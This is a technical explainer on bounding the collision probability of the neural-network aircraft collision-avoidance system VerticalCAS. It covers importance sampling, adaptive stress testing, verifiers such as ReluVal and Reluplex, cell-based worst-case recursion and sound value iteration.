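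The error can also be in the estimate itself. Suppose a system fails in two ways, each with probability 0.000001: when an intruder above descends late, and when an intruder below climbs late. The true failure probability is 0.000002. A team that knows only about the first kind designs a sampling distribution that produces it half the time and almost never produces the second. In 10,000 runs it sees about 5,000 failures, each with a weight of 0.000001/0.5 = 0.000002. The estimate is

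$$\hat p = \frac{5{,}000 \times 0.000002}{10{,}000} = 0.000001,$$

half the true value. The reported standard error is 1 percent of the estimate, so the truth lies about 100 standard errors away, and nothing in the data gives any hint of this.

The estimate may still be unbiased. If the sampling distribution produces the second kind of failure once in 100 million draws, one study in 10,000 will contain such a failure. The failure has a weight of 100, so that study's estimate of the failure probability will be about 0.01, or 5,000 times the true value. The average over all studies is correct, even though almost every study's estimate is too low by a factor of two.

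*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) applies importance sampling to language models and uses the term "under-coverage" for a sampling distribution that gives some failures too little probability. It warns that the estimate can then collapse even though failures have become more frequent in the sample. A standard precaution is to draw half the encounters from the encounter model, which keeps every weight at or below 2. Unknown kinds of failure can then appear in that half at their natural rate, but ruling them out takes as many draws from the encounter model as plain simulation would.

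### The cross-entropy method

Choosing a good sampling distribution by hand is difficult. The cross-entropy method, which Kroese, Rubinstein and Glynn describe in *The Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation*, adjusts one automatically. The team first chooses a family of distributions with adjustable parameters, such as the average vertical rate of the intruder. It then repeats these steps:

1. Draw a batch of encounters from the current distribution and simulate them.
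2. Keep the most dangerous, say the tenth in which the aircraft came closest.
3. Weight each of these by $m(x)/q(x)$, and choose the parameters that make the weighted group most likely.
4. Use the new distribution for the next batch, with a stricter idea of "dangerous".

The cutoff might be a vertical separation of 800 ft in the first batch, 400 ft in the second and eventually 100 ft, when the batch contains many NMACs. A last round of importance sampling with the final distribution gives the estimate. *Real-Time Stochastic Assessment of Dynamic N-1 Grid Contingencies* (2025) uses this procedure to estimate the probability of rare failures in power grids.

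The method makes under-coverage more likely if the first dangerous encounters are all of one kind. The next distribution favors that kind, so the next batch contains fewer of the others, and after a few rounds they may disappear. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) likewise warns that estimates become less stable when failures fall into several separate groups. Another approach, subset simulation, breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. An event with a probability of one in a million might need six stages, with one in ten encounters passing each stage. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines this idea with adaptive importance sampling to handle several kinds of failure.

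Long encounters cause another difficulty, one that plain simulation avoids. The weight is a product with one factor for every random choice. In VerticalCAS, the intruder chooses among three accelerations with equal probability each second. Suppose the sampling distribution raises the probability of the downward acceleration to 1/2 and lowers the others to 1/4 each. Every downward choice then multiplies the weight by 2/3, and every other choice multiplies it by 4/3. After 40 seconds, the weights range from 0.00000009 to about 99,000, and a handful of runs can dominate the average. Chan and Kroese (2010) note that such weights can make the cross-entropy estimate unreliable when there are many random variables.

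Some newer methods first build an approximation of the simulator that takes less compute to run. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose which cases to simulate next. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* recommends three stages: find the likely failure region, concentrate the tests there, then certify the failure probability statistically. The first stage is critical because the later tests give little information about regions it misses.

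### Adaptive stress testing

Stanford AI Lab's *Black box safety validation* distinguishes three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. Adaptive stress testing does the second. Starting from a fixed state $s_0$, it looks for the random disturbances $x_0, \ldots, x_{T-1}$ that solve

$$\max \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} m(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to } s_T \text{ being an NMAC}.$$

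The search uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. The program controls the disturbances, such as the pilots' maneuvers, and tries to make the collision avoidance system fail. It gets a bonus if an NMAC occurs. Otherwise, it loses more points the farther apart the aircraft stayed. At each step it also receives the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, so that likely disturbances score higher than unlikely ones.

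Lee and colleagues applied this to prototypes of ACAS X that the FAA supplied as compiled software with a hidden internal state. Their search controlled only the seeds of the simulator's random number generator. Because it could not read or set the hidden state, it returned to an earlier moment by replaying the same seeds from the start. They searched 100 two-aircraft encounters and found NMACs in 18. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, plain simulation found no NMACs. In several of the 18, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that the simulated pilots took to respond.

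They also searched 100 encounters with three aircraft and found 25 NMACs. In some of these, each aircraft received conflicting coordination messages from the other two, and all three were told to follow the same climb rate. The ACAS X developers already knew this could happen and were working on it.

The 18 percent is the success rate of the search, not an estimate of the failure probability, because the program steered every encounter toward an NMAC. When it found none, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether no NMAC was possible from that starting state or the search had missed one.

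When the search finds a sequence of disturbances that leads to a failure, and the model has a finite number of possible disturbances, the probability of that sequence is a lower bound on $p(s_0)$, but usually a very weak one. In VerticalCAS, no combination of accelerations has a probability above 1/6 in any second, so no 40-second sequence has a probability above $(1/6)^{40}$, or about $10^{-31}$. The failure probability from the same state could still be several percent, because it is the sum of the probabilities of an enormous number of failing sequences.

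## Finding every advisory the network can give in a region

A guarantee has to cover every state in $S_0$, including those that fall between the points of any simulation grid. To do this, Katz and colleagues divide the network's input space into boxes, called cells, and treat each cell as one unit. A VerticalCAS cell specifies a range for each of the four numerical inputs. The previous advisory needs no range because each of its nine values has its own network, and so its own cells. For example, one cell in the full analysis covers states in which the intruder is 656.25 to 664.06 ft below the ownship and descending at 77.34 to 78.13 ft/s, while the ownship descends at 99.22 to 100 ft/s.

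For each cell $c$, Katz and colleagues find a set $\mathcal{A}_c$ of advisories that the network could give somewhere in that cell. The set needs only "climb" if the network gives that advisory throughout the cell, but it needs at least two advisories if the boundary between two runs through the cell.

The set may include advisories that the network never gives in the cell, but it must include every advisory that the network does give. The later probability calculation assumes the worst advisory in the set, so an extra advisory can only raise the bound or leave it unchanged. Omitting one could make the bound lower than the true failure probability, which would make the guarantee false.

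Running the network at sample points can show that it gives an advisory somewhere in the cell, but ruling an advisory out requires a proof that covers every point in the cell. Neural network verifiers provide such proofs.

### Bounding the outputs over a box

Katz and colleagues used a verifier called ReluVal. Its developers, Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), explain it in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* with a network small enough to work through by hand. The network has two inputs, $x$ and $y$, and two hidden units, which compute $2x+3y$ and $x+y$ and then apply a ReLU. The output is the first unit minus the second. The task is to prove that the output is at most 20 whenever $x$ is between 4 and 6 and $y$ is between 1 and 5.

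The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. The first hidden unit lies between 11 and 27, and the second between 5 and 11. Both are always positive, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged. The output is then at least $11 - 11 = 0$ and at most $27 - 5 = 22$. This upper bound is too high to prove the claim.

The network can't reach 22. The first unit equals 27 only when $x=6$ and $y=5$, and the second equals 5 only when $x=4$ and $y=1$. Interval arithmetic treats the two units as independent, although they share the same inputs.

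Symbolic propagation instead keeps each value as a formula in the inputs. The output is $(2x+3y)-(x+y) = x+2y$, which lies between 6 and 16, and this proves the claim. In Wang and colleagues' tests, symbolic propagation removed about 86 percent of the excess width that plain interval arithmetic produced.

In a larger network, ReluVal gives every unit two linear formulas in the inputs, one that is never above the unit's true value and one that is never below it. To get an upper formula for the next layer, it multiplies positive weights by the upper formulas and negative weights by the lower ones. For a lower formula it does the reverse. What happens at a ReLU depends on the unit's range over the box:

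- If the unit is never negative, ReluVal passes both formulas on unchanged.
- If the unit is never positive, ReluVal replaces both formulas with zero.
- If the unit can have either sign, no single linear formula describes the result. ReluVal sets the lower formula to zero. If the upper formula can itself be negative somewhere in the box, ReluVal replaces it with the largest value it takes there.

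The third case loses precision because the constant no longer depends on $x$ and $y$. Wang and colleagues prove that the final range still contains every output the network can produce, and ReluVal rounds its bounds outward to allow for floating-point error.

### From bounds to advisories

VerticalCAS gives the advisory with the highest score, so its analysis has to compare outputs. Suppose the output of the small network is the score for "climb". Add a third hidden unit that computes $x-y$ and applies a ReLU, and add scores for two more advisories:

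| Advisory | Score | Computed range over the box |
|---|---|---|
| Climb | $\text{ReLU}(2x+3y) - \text{ReLU}(x+y)$ | 6 to 16 |
| Descend | $\text{ReLU}(x+y)$ | 5 to 11 |
| Clear of conflict | $\text{ReLU}(x-y) + 2$ | 2 to 7 |

The ranges overlap, so on their own they exclude nothing. But the score for "climb" minus the score for "descend" is $(x+2y)-(x+y) = y$, which is at least 1 everywhere in the box. The network therefore never chooses "descend" here. In general, a verifier can exclude advisory $a$ from cell $c$ if it finds a rival $b$ with

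$$Q_b(s) - Q_a(s) > 0 \quad \text{for every } s \text{ in } c.$$

A positive lower bound on the difference is enough to prove this.

"Clear of conflict" is harder to exclude. Over the box, $x-y$ runs from $-1$ to 5, so the input to the third unit can be negative or positive, and ReluVal can only bound the unit's output between 0 and 5. The score for "climb" is at least 6 and the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 7, so the lower bound on the difference is $-1$. Because this bound is negative, ReluVal can't exclude "clear of conflict", and the set for this cell has to be {climb, clear of conflict}.

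The network advises "climb" at every point in the box. Where $x \ge y$, the difference is $(x+2y)-(x-y)-2 = 3y-2$, which is at least 1. Where $x < y$, it is $x+2y-2$, which is more than 10. But the negative bound alone doesn't rule out "clear of conflict" in some corner of the box, so dropping that advisory would be a guess.

Splitting the box at $y=3$ shows that "climb" is the only possible advisory in each half. In the half where $y$ is between 1 and 3, $x-y$ is always positive, so the formula $3y-2$ is exact and "climb" wins by at least 1. In the half where $y$ is between 3 and 5, the ReLU gives at most 3, and "climb" wins by at least $10-5=5$.

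Wang and colleagues prove that splitting works in general. Cutting every side of a box into $N$ equal parts shrinks the upper limit on the excess width of the output range in proportion to $1/N$. Splitting can therefore remove advisories that are in the set only because the bounds are loose. Where a real boundary between two advisories crosses the box, though, some cells will still contain points on both sides, however small the cells become.

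*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019), a survey of such tools, also describes ReluVal as combining symbolic bounds with a search that repeatedly splits the input region. That region must be a box, which suits an input space divided into cells.

### Searching for an exact answer

An older verifier, Reluplex, solves the same problem without loose bounds. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (*Reluplex*, 2017) built it by extending the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear inequalities. (Guy Katz, the first author, is not the Katz of the VerticalCAS study.) To find out whether a network can advise "clear of conflict" in a cell, the analyst uses Reluplex to search the cell for a point where that advisory's score is at least as high as all the others. Reluplex either finds such a point or proves that none exists.

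Reluplex represents each ReLU with two variables, its input and its output. During the search it lets these variables violate the ReLU relation, then fixes the violations one at a time. If that isn't enough, it splits a ReLU into two cases, one where the output equals the input and one where the output is zero. In the small network these are the cases $x \ge y$ and $x < y$ worked out above. Neither case contains a point where the network gives "clear of conflict", so Reluplex would exclude that advisory without cutting the box.

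The number of cases makes this difficult. A network with $n$ ReLUs has up to $2^n$ combinations, so a VerticalCAS network, which has 125 ReLUs, has up to about $4 \times 10^{37}$. Reluplex can usually ignore most of them, but Katz, Barrett and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every instance.

In *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019) applied Reluplex to earlier VerticalCAS networks with six hidden layers of 45 units. They called an advisory "safeable" if, after the ownship follows it for one second, the strongest climb or descent available can still prevent an NMAC. They then searched for states where the network gives an unsafeable advisory even though a safeable one exists. The 42,032 queries took 11 hours on nine threads and found 3,957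 such states (about 9 percent of queries), most often with the advisory "clear of conflict". This percentage is not a failure rate, because the queries covered only regions where a wrong advisory would be dangerous.

Sydney Katz and colleagues chose ReluVal for the probability bound because it was fast on collision avoidance networks. Wang and colleagues had found it about 200 times faster than Reluplex on average. ReluVal proved one property within four hours that Reluplex had not settled after more than five days.

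### Small cells only where the advisory changes

Small cells give more precise sets, but most of them would be wasted on regions where the network gives the same advisory throughout. Katz and colleagues therefore start with one cell that covers the whole input space of a network and split it only where necessary:

1. Take a cell from the list and run the verifier to find $\mathcal{A}_c$.
2. If the set has one advisory, keep the cell.
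3. If the set has several and the cell is already at the minimum size, keep the cell with all of them.
4. Otherwise, split the cell and put the pieces on the list.

The procedure stops when the list is empty. A piece can't have an advisory that its parent lacked, so the verifier has to check only the advisories still possible in the parent. If an analyst stops early, the sets found so far are valid but coarser.

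Katz and colleagues tried two ways of splitting. "All split" halves the cell along every dimension, which turns one four-dimensional cell into 16.

"Informed split" first runs the network at the cell's 16 corners, which takes far less computing than a call to the verifier. If two corners receive different advisories, the cell contains both, so the program can split it without calling the verifier. The program also uses the corner advisories to choose where to cut. Suppose the network advises "climb" at every corner with the intruder at the lower altitude and "descend" at every corner with the intruder at the higher one. Only altitude changes the advisory at these corners, so the program halves the altitude range and leaves the other three ranges alone, which produces two cells instead of 16.

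If the network gives the same advisory at every corner of a cell, the program still has to call the verifier, because the network could give a different advisory inside the cell. A cell at the minimum size also needs the verifier even if its corners have different advisories, since the network might give another advisory in the interior, one that it gives at none of the corners.

Katz and colleagues timed both strategies on a single 4.2 GHz processor, first with the intruder's vertical rate fixed at −90 ft/s and then on the full model:

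| Strategy | Intruder's rate fixed | Full model |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform grid of minimum-size cells | 235.5 s | 16,000 s (estimated) |
| All split | 21.9 s | 2,500.3 s |
| Informed split | 5.5 s | 655.6 s |

The figure of 16,000 seconds, or about four and a half hours, is estimated from the time it takes to verify one cell of the minimum size. Informed split reduced this to 11 minutes.

Four and a half hours would have been practical, but the gap widens as the cells get smaller. Halving the minimum size in all four dimensions multiplies the number of cells in a uniform grid by 16. The boundaries between advisories are three-dimensional surfaces in the four-dimensional space, so the number of small cells needed to cover them grows only about eightfold. Fewer cells also shorten the probability calculation, which splits some of them further.

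### Why this does not extend to images

In the worst case, the adaptive method produces the full uniform grid, which grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With 100 slices per input, four inputs give 100 million cells and six give a trillion. Each added input also doubles the number of corners, so informed split eventually becomes impractical too. For networks with more inputs, Katz and colleagues suggest using the network's gradients to choose which dimensions to split, as ReluVal does when it refines a box. ReluVal estimates how strongly each input can affect the output, multiplies that estimate by the input's range, and splits the input with the largest product.

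Dividing the input region into cells is impractical for images, even with better choices of where to cut. A grayscale image of 64 by 64 pixels has 4,096 inputs, so halving the range of each pixel once would produce $2^{4096}$ cells. The method suits controllers that receive a few physical quantities, such as altitudes and speeds, but a collision avoidance system that worked directly from camera images would need a different approach.

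Larger cells require fewer calls to the verifier, but each call tends to take longer because more ReLUs are undecided.

### What verifiers can do now

Verifiers have improved much since ReluVal. Researchers compare them in an annual competition, where each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool must either prove the property or supply an input that violates it. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track. Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University created in two months using Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

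The leading tools keep linear bounds where ReluVal would fall back on a constant, and they use graphics processors to examine many pieces of a problem at once. The small network shows why the linear bounds help. Over the box, $x-y$ runs from $-1$ to 5, and the output of its ReLU never rises above the straight line that joins the two ends:

$$\text{ReLU}(x-y) \le \tfrac{5}{6}(x-y+1).$$

With this in place of the constant 5, "climb" beats "clear of conflict" by at least

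$$(x+2y) - 2 - \tfrac{5}{6}(x-y+1) = \tfrac{1}{6}x + \tfrac{17}{6}(y-1),$$

which is at least 2/3 because $x$ is at least 4 and $y$ is at least 1. The verifier can now exclude "clear of conflict" without splitting anything. If linear bounds are not enough, current tools split the input box, as ReluVal does, or split undecided ReLUs into their two cases, as Reluplex does.

One benchmark in the competition uses the 45 prototype ACAS Xu networks from the Reluplex study. Each network has five inputs and 300 ReLUs, scores five possible turn advisories, and gives the one with the lowest score. Four properties apply to all 45 networks and six more apply to one network each, for a total of 186 tasks. In the original study, these tasks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, with a limit of 116 seconds per task, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and a tool called PyRAT each solved all 186.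 They proved that the property held in 139 tasks and found violations in the other 47. PyRAT needed less than three seconds for most of the tasks.

Verifiers can also handle much larger networks if the region is small enough. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 tasks for VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but each task covered only changes to the pixels of one image. Even the best tools can fail on tasks of this kind. On a set of 60 image tasks, many of them chosen for their difficulty, α,β-CROWN solved 38.

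A verifier can also be wrong. In the main track, eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. A false counterexample would only leave an extra advisory in $\mathcal{A}_c$, but a false proof would remove one that the network gives.

### One decision at a time

Each ACAS Xu benchmark property concerns a single decision. One typical property requires a network to advise "clear of conflict" whenever the intruder is far enough away. Another forbids that advisory when the intruder is close and on a collision course. Marzari and colleagues call checking such properties "step-wise" verification, as opposed to "multi-step" verification, which follows the aircraft through the whole encounter. All but one of the formal methods in their table are step-wise.

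Solving all 186 tasks therefore does not show how an encounter ends. A network could satisfy every property and still lead two aircraft into an NMAC through a series of decisions that each looked acceptable. In the VerticalCAS model, the ownship can also accelerate downward after a correct instruction to climb. The 47 violations would not necessarily cause collisions, because the aircraft may never reach the states where the violations occur, or a later advisory may correct the mistake.

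The sets $\mathcal{A}_c$ have the same limitation. They show which advisories the network could give in each cell, but not where the aircraft would go next.

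## Computing an upper bound on the collision probability

Katz and colleagues use the sets $\mathcal{A}_c$ and the dynamics model to calculate an upper bound for each cell on the failure probability of every state inside it. Their calculation follows the exact recursion for $p(s)$, but assumes the worst case wherever the states in a cell might behave differently.

### From single states to cells

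For a single state $s$, the network gives one advisory, $a = \pi(s)$, and the model then allows a finite number of outcomes (nine in VerticalCAS). Write $t_{a,i}$ for the probability of outcome $i$, and $s'_i$ for the state it leads to. The exact recursion becomes

$$p(s) = \sum_i t_{a,i}\, p(s'_i).$$

A computer cannot solve this equation separately for every state, because altitude and vertical rate are continuous. It could compute values at grid points and interpolate between them, as Katz and colleagues did when they analyzed the lookup table for comparison. But interpolated values can be too low, so they are not guaranteed upper bounds.

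Replacing the state with a cell $c$ creates two uncertainties. The network may give different advisories in different parts of the cell, so the analysis takes the worst result over all advisories in $\mathcal{A}_c$. Each outcome also leads to a region of possible next states, which may overlap several cells with different values, so the analysis uses the highest of those values.

In the cell described earlier, the intruder is 656.25 to 664.06 ft below the ownship and descending at 77.34 to 78.13 ft/s, while the ownship descends at 99.22 to 100 ft/s. If neither aircraft accelerates, the gap shrinks by 21.09 to 22.66 ft in the next second, which leaves the intruder 633.59 to 642.97 ft below. The range of altitudes has grown from 7.8 ft to 9.4 ft because the states in the cell have slightly different vertical rates. If the next cells are also 7.8 ft high, the range is too wide to fit inside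 one of them, and here it overlaps two. If those two had values of 0.05 and 0.06, the analysis would use 0.06 for the whole cell, even for the states that move into the cell with the lower value.

Let $U(c)$ be the value of cell $c$, and let $\mathcal{C}'_{a,i}$ be the set of cells that outcome $i$ could reach from $c$ after advisory $a$. The recursion for cells is

$$U(c) = \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}_c} \sum_{c'} T(c' \mid c,a)\, U(c'),$$

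where the transition probabilities send the whole probability of each outcome to the worst cell it can reach:

$$T(c' \mid c,a) = \sum_i \begin{cases} t_{a,i} & \text{if } c' \text{ has the highest value in } \mathcal{C}'_{a,i}, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If several cells tie for the highest value, the analysis picks any one of them. Substituting the second formula into the first gives a shorter version:

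$$U(c) = \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}_c} \sum_i t_{a,i} \max_{c' \in \mathcal{C}'_{a,i}} U(c').$$

At $\tau = 0$, every cell that overlaps the NMAC region even slightly gets the value 1, and all other cells get 0. The cells are 7.8125 ft high, so the 100 ft boundary falls inside the cell that runs from 93.75 to 101.56 ft, and every altitude difference up to 101.56 ft counts as an NMAC.

The highest $U(c)$ among the cells at $\tau = 40$ is the number $u$ in the guarantee. The calculation also produces a value for every cell at smaller $\tau$, so an analyst can read off a separate bound for encounters that begin at $\tau = 15$, for example.

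In VerticalCAS, the ownship's next acceleration depends on the previous advisory, which is the same throughout a cell, so the outcome probabilities and the next altitudes are the same for every advisory in $\mathcal{A}_c$. The new advisory only determines which of the nine networks the system uses next, and therefore which network's cells the analysis looks up. If $\mathcal{A}_c$ is {climb, clear of conflict}, the analysis looks up the same altitudes and vertical rates in two sets of cells and keeps the worse result.

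The formula also requires each outcome to have the same probability everywhere in the cell. If a network chose advisories at random, with probabilities that varied from state to state, the calculation would need a range for each probability, as Bacci and Parker (2022) explain in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

### Why the bound is never too low

$U(c)$ is the exact failure probability of an imaginary system in which an opponent tries to cause an NMAC. Each second, the opponent picks an advisory from $\mathcal{A}_c$, sees the random outcome, and then picks any cell that this outcome could reach. The opponent could always copy what the real system does, so its best strategy leads to an NMAC at least as often as in the real system.

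Assume for now that all the states in a cell have the same whole-number $\tau$. Then we can prove formally, by induction on $\tau$, that $p(s) \le U(c)$ for every cell $c$ and every state $s$ in it.

At $\tau = 0$, a state is either an NMAC or safe. If it is an NMAC, then $p(s) = 1$, and $U(c) = 1$ because its cell $c$ overlaps the NMAC region. If it is safe, then $p(s) = 0 \le U(c)$.

Now suppose the claim holds for every cell at $\tau - 1$, and take a state $s$ in a cell $c$ at $\tau$. Let $a$ be the advisory that the network gives at $s$. Outcome $i$ leads to a state $s'_i$, which lies in one of the cells in $\mathcal{C}'_{a,i}$. By assumption, $p(s'_i)$ is no higher than the value of that cell, and so no higher than the highest value in $\mathcal{C}'_{a,i}$. Therefore

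$$p(s) = \sum_i t_{a,i}\, p(s'_i) \;\le\; \sum_i t_{a,i} \max_{c' \in \mathcal{C}'_{a,i}} U(c') \;\le\; U(c).$$

The last step holds because $a$ is in $\mathcal{A}_c$ and $U(c)$ is the maximum over that set. The claim therefore holds at $\tau$, and by induction at every $\tau$ up to 40.

The argument fails if the verifier wrongly excludes an advisory, if the computed region omits a possible next state, or if a next state lies outside all the cells. In the cell used above, the ownship is descending at almost 100 ft/s, the limit of the range. If it accelerates downward at $g/3$, it reaches about 110 ft/s, which no cell covers. The model has to cap the vertical rate, or the analyst has to give such states the value 1.

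Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prove a similar result for controllers whose commands sometimes misfire, by induction on the number of steps remaining. To handle the first uncertainty, they cut each cell so that the controller gives a single command throughout each piece, and then take the worst piece, rather than assuming that any command in the set could apply anywhere in the cell.

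### A one-step example

Suppose that one second remains and that, unlike in VerticalCAS, the ownship responds to a new advisory at once. In some cell the network could advise "climb" or "clear of conflict". Each advisory has three possible outcomes, with probabilities borrowed from VerticalCAS:

| Advisory | Probability of outcome | Where it leads from this cell | Added to the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
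| Climb | 0.5 | never to an NMAC cell | 0 |
| Climb | 0.3 | never to an NMAC cell | 0 |
| Climb | 0.2 | to an NMAC cell from some states | 0.2 |
| Clear of conflict | 0.34 | to an NMAC cell from some states | 0.34 |
| Clear of conflict | 0.33 | to an NMAC from every state | 0.33 |
| Clear of conflict | 0.33 | never to an NMAC cell | 0 |

The total is 0.2 for "climb" and 0.67 for "clear of conflict". The analysis keeps the worse one, so $U(c) = 0.67$.

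After the cell is split in two, the verifier finds that the network always advises "climb" in one half and "clear of conflict" in the other. None of the three outcomes from the "climb" half reaches an NMAC cell, so the value of that half is 0. In the "clear of conflict" half, the outcome with probability 0.34 no longer reaches an NMAC cell. Only one of the outcomes with probability 0.33 still does, so the value is 0.33.

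The bound for the original cell has fallen from 0.67 to 0.33. Further splitting cannot lower it, because every state in the second half fails with probability 0.33.

### Two sources of slack

Katz and colleagues identify two reasons why $U(c)$ can be higher than the true failure probability. *Policy overapproximation error* arises when the analysis applies an advisory to states where the network never gives it. *Worst-case transition error* arises when the analysis sends every state in a cell to the worst cell any of them could reach.

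Both errors affect the half of the example cell where the network advises "climb". The true failure probability there is 0, but the bound before the split was 0.67. Even if the verifier had shown that the network advises "climb" throughout the original cell, the bound would still have been 0.2, because one outcome reaches an NMAC cell from states in the other half. That 0.2 is worst-case transition error, and the remaining 0.47 is policy overapproximation error because it comes from an advisory that the network never gives in this half.

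In the other half, the true probability is 0.33, and the excess of 0.34 comes entirely from worst-case transition error. The analysis used the right advisory there, but it counted an outcome as leading to an NMAC cell when that outcome does so only from the half where the network advises "climb".

The analysis also chooses the worst cell separately for each outcome. If one outcome is dangerous only from the top of a cell and another only from the bottom, the bound adds both probabilities, although no single state carries both risks. Katz and colleagues illustrate the method with a toy world in which an agent on slippery ground tries to avoid a pit. From one cell, a single outcome could lead to cells with values from 0.03 to 0.13, and the analysis uses 0.13 for every state in the starting cell.

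The adaptive procedure described earlier reduces policy overapproximation error by splitting cells where the advisory changes. But worst-case transition error also occurs in cells with only one possible advisory. The procedure leaves those cells as large as it can, and the error can build up from one second to the next.

Suppose, for example, that the gap between two aircraft closes at exactly 5 ft/s, with no randomness and no advisories. Over 40 seconds it shrinks by 200 ft, so an intruder that starts more than 300 ft above the ownship never causes an NMAC. If the altitudes are divided into cells 125 ft high, the cell from 0 to 125 ft overlaps the NMAC region, so it gets the value 1 at $\tau = 0$. At $\tau = 1$, states in the cell from 125 to 250 ft move to between 120 and 245 ft. A few of them enter the cell below, so the whole upper cell gets the value 1. At $\tau = 2$, the same thing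 happens to the cell from 250 to 375 ft.

The region with the value 1 therefore grows by 125 ft every second, although the aircraft move only 5 ft closer. By $\tau = 40$ it extends to 5,125 ft. With cells 7.8125 ft high, it extends to only 414 ft, which is much closer to the true limit of 300 ft. So large cells can produce a bound of 1.0 even when most of the starting states are safe.

### Why one backward pass is enough

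The calculation is finite because $\tau$ falls by one each second. A cell at $\tau = 12$, for example, depends only on cells at $\tau = 11$. The computer can therefore start from the known values at $\tau = 0$ and work back to $\tau = 40$, calculating each cell once, as in the dynamic programming behind ACAS X. It should round each sum upward, because ordinary rounding could leave a value slightly too low.

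The same approach works in any model that can never return to an earlier state. *The Revised Practitioner's Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms* (Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues, 2026) describes a general version for models with some loops. This version groups states that can reach one another and solves the groups in reverse order, so that the values each group depends on are already computed. Without loops, every group is a single state, and the method reduces to a backward pass.

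Grouping states into cells can create loops that the encounter itself does not have. If a cell covers $\tau$ from 20 to 24, a state at $\tau = 24$ may still be in the same cell one second later. The cell's value then depends on itself, so the computer cannot calculate all the values in a single pass, whatever order it uses.

The analyst can instead update all the cells repeatedly. NMAC cells start with the value 1 and all others with 0. Each sweep then applies the formula to every cell, using the values from the previous sweep. After $k$ sweeps, $U(c)$ is an upper bound on the probability of an NMAC within $k$ seconds. The proof is the same induction, with the number of sweeps in place of $\tau$. No encounter that starts at $\tau = 40$ or below lasts more than 40 seconds, so 40 sweeps are enough for a valid bound.

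Katz and colleagues' pseudocode starts from these same values and repeats the sweeps "until convergence", without specifying a test. A common test is to stop once a sweep changes no value by more than a small threshold. When each cell has a single $\tau$, this test would not stop too early in VerticalCAS. The formula only averages values from one second earlier, so the highest value cannot rise as $\tau$ increases. The highest value at $\tau = 40$ is 0.0605, so it is at least that high at every smaller $\tau$. Sweep $k$ is the first to reach the cells at $\tau = k$, so each of the first 40 sweeps raises some cell from 0 to at least 0.0605.

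### Stopping too early in models with loops

Other systems, such as a surveillance drone that circles until someone recalls it, have no countdown and can pass through the same states many times. *Value iteration*, the usual way to calculate their failure probability, sets the value of every non-failure state to zero, then updates the values repeatedly until the changes fall below a threshold. After $k$ sweeps, each value is the probability of failing within $k$ steps. This is a lower bound on $p(s)$ because it leaves out later failures, which can still be likely even when a sweep changes the values very little.

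Suppose that each second the drone has a 0.0000005 chance of colliding and the same chance of landing safely, and otherwise keeps circling. The two outcomes are equally likely and one must eventually happen, so the collision probability is 0.5. The first sweep of value iteration gives 0.0000005. If the stopping threshold is 0.000001, the default in most software for such calculations, the program stops there and reports a collision probability a million times too low.

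This can happen with established software. Haddad and Monmege, in *Reachability in MDPs*, tested PRISM, a widely used program for such calculations, on a chain of 21 states with failure at one end and safety at the other. The process starts in the middle. After each step outward, it has an even chance of moving one state further or returning to the middle. By symmetry, the probability of failure is 1/2. But reaching either end takes ten moves in a row in the same direction, so after ten sweeps the calculated probability is only 1/1,024, or about 0.000977. With a threshold of 0.001, PRISM stopped there, reported that the calculation had converged, and returned that value as its answer. *Interval Iteration for Markov Decision Processes* reports that another program, MRMC, returned 0 on a chain of 41 states.

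Lowering the threshold can reduce the error in a particular case, but it doesn't establish how large the error is. In *Sound Value Iteration*, Quatmann and Katoen (2018) ran PRISM and a similar program, Storm, on a small model where the correct probability was 0.75. With a threshold of one in a million, both returned 0.7248, an error about 25,000 times larger than the threshold. A threshold of one in 100 million gave 0.7497. In *Optimistic Value Iteration*, Hartmanns and Kaminski (2019) write that the threshold generally has "no formal relation whatsoever" to the final error.

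Switching to a different algorithm does not always help. On a harder version of the chain, Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues found that linear programming and policy iteration, which are exact in theory, also returned wrong answers once the chain was long enough. Two of the linear programming solvers could handle longer chains with a stricter error tolerance, but every setting still failed at some length. Storm's exact arithmetic gave the right answers but took longer.

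To give a reliable upper bound, the values must start above the true probabilities. If every state whose outcome is still undecided starts at 1 instead of 0, the values fall with each sweep but never drop below the true probabilities, so the analyst can stop at any time. However, the bound may take a long time to become useful. For the circling drone, it is 0.9999995 after one sweep and takes about 3.9 million sweeps to fall below 0.51.

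*Interval iteration* runs both calculations together and stops when the upper and lower values are close enough. On the chain of 21 states, Haddad and Monmege's version took 10,548 sweeps to place the probability between 0.4995 and 0.5005. On Quatmann and Katoen's model, it took about 300,000 sweeps. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025) points out that the upper and lower values may never meet in floating-point arithmetic.

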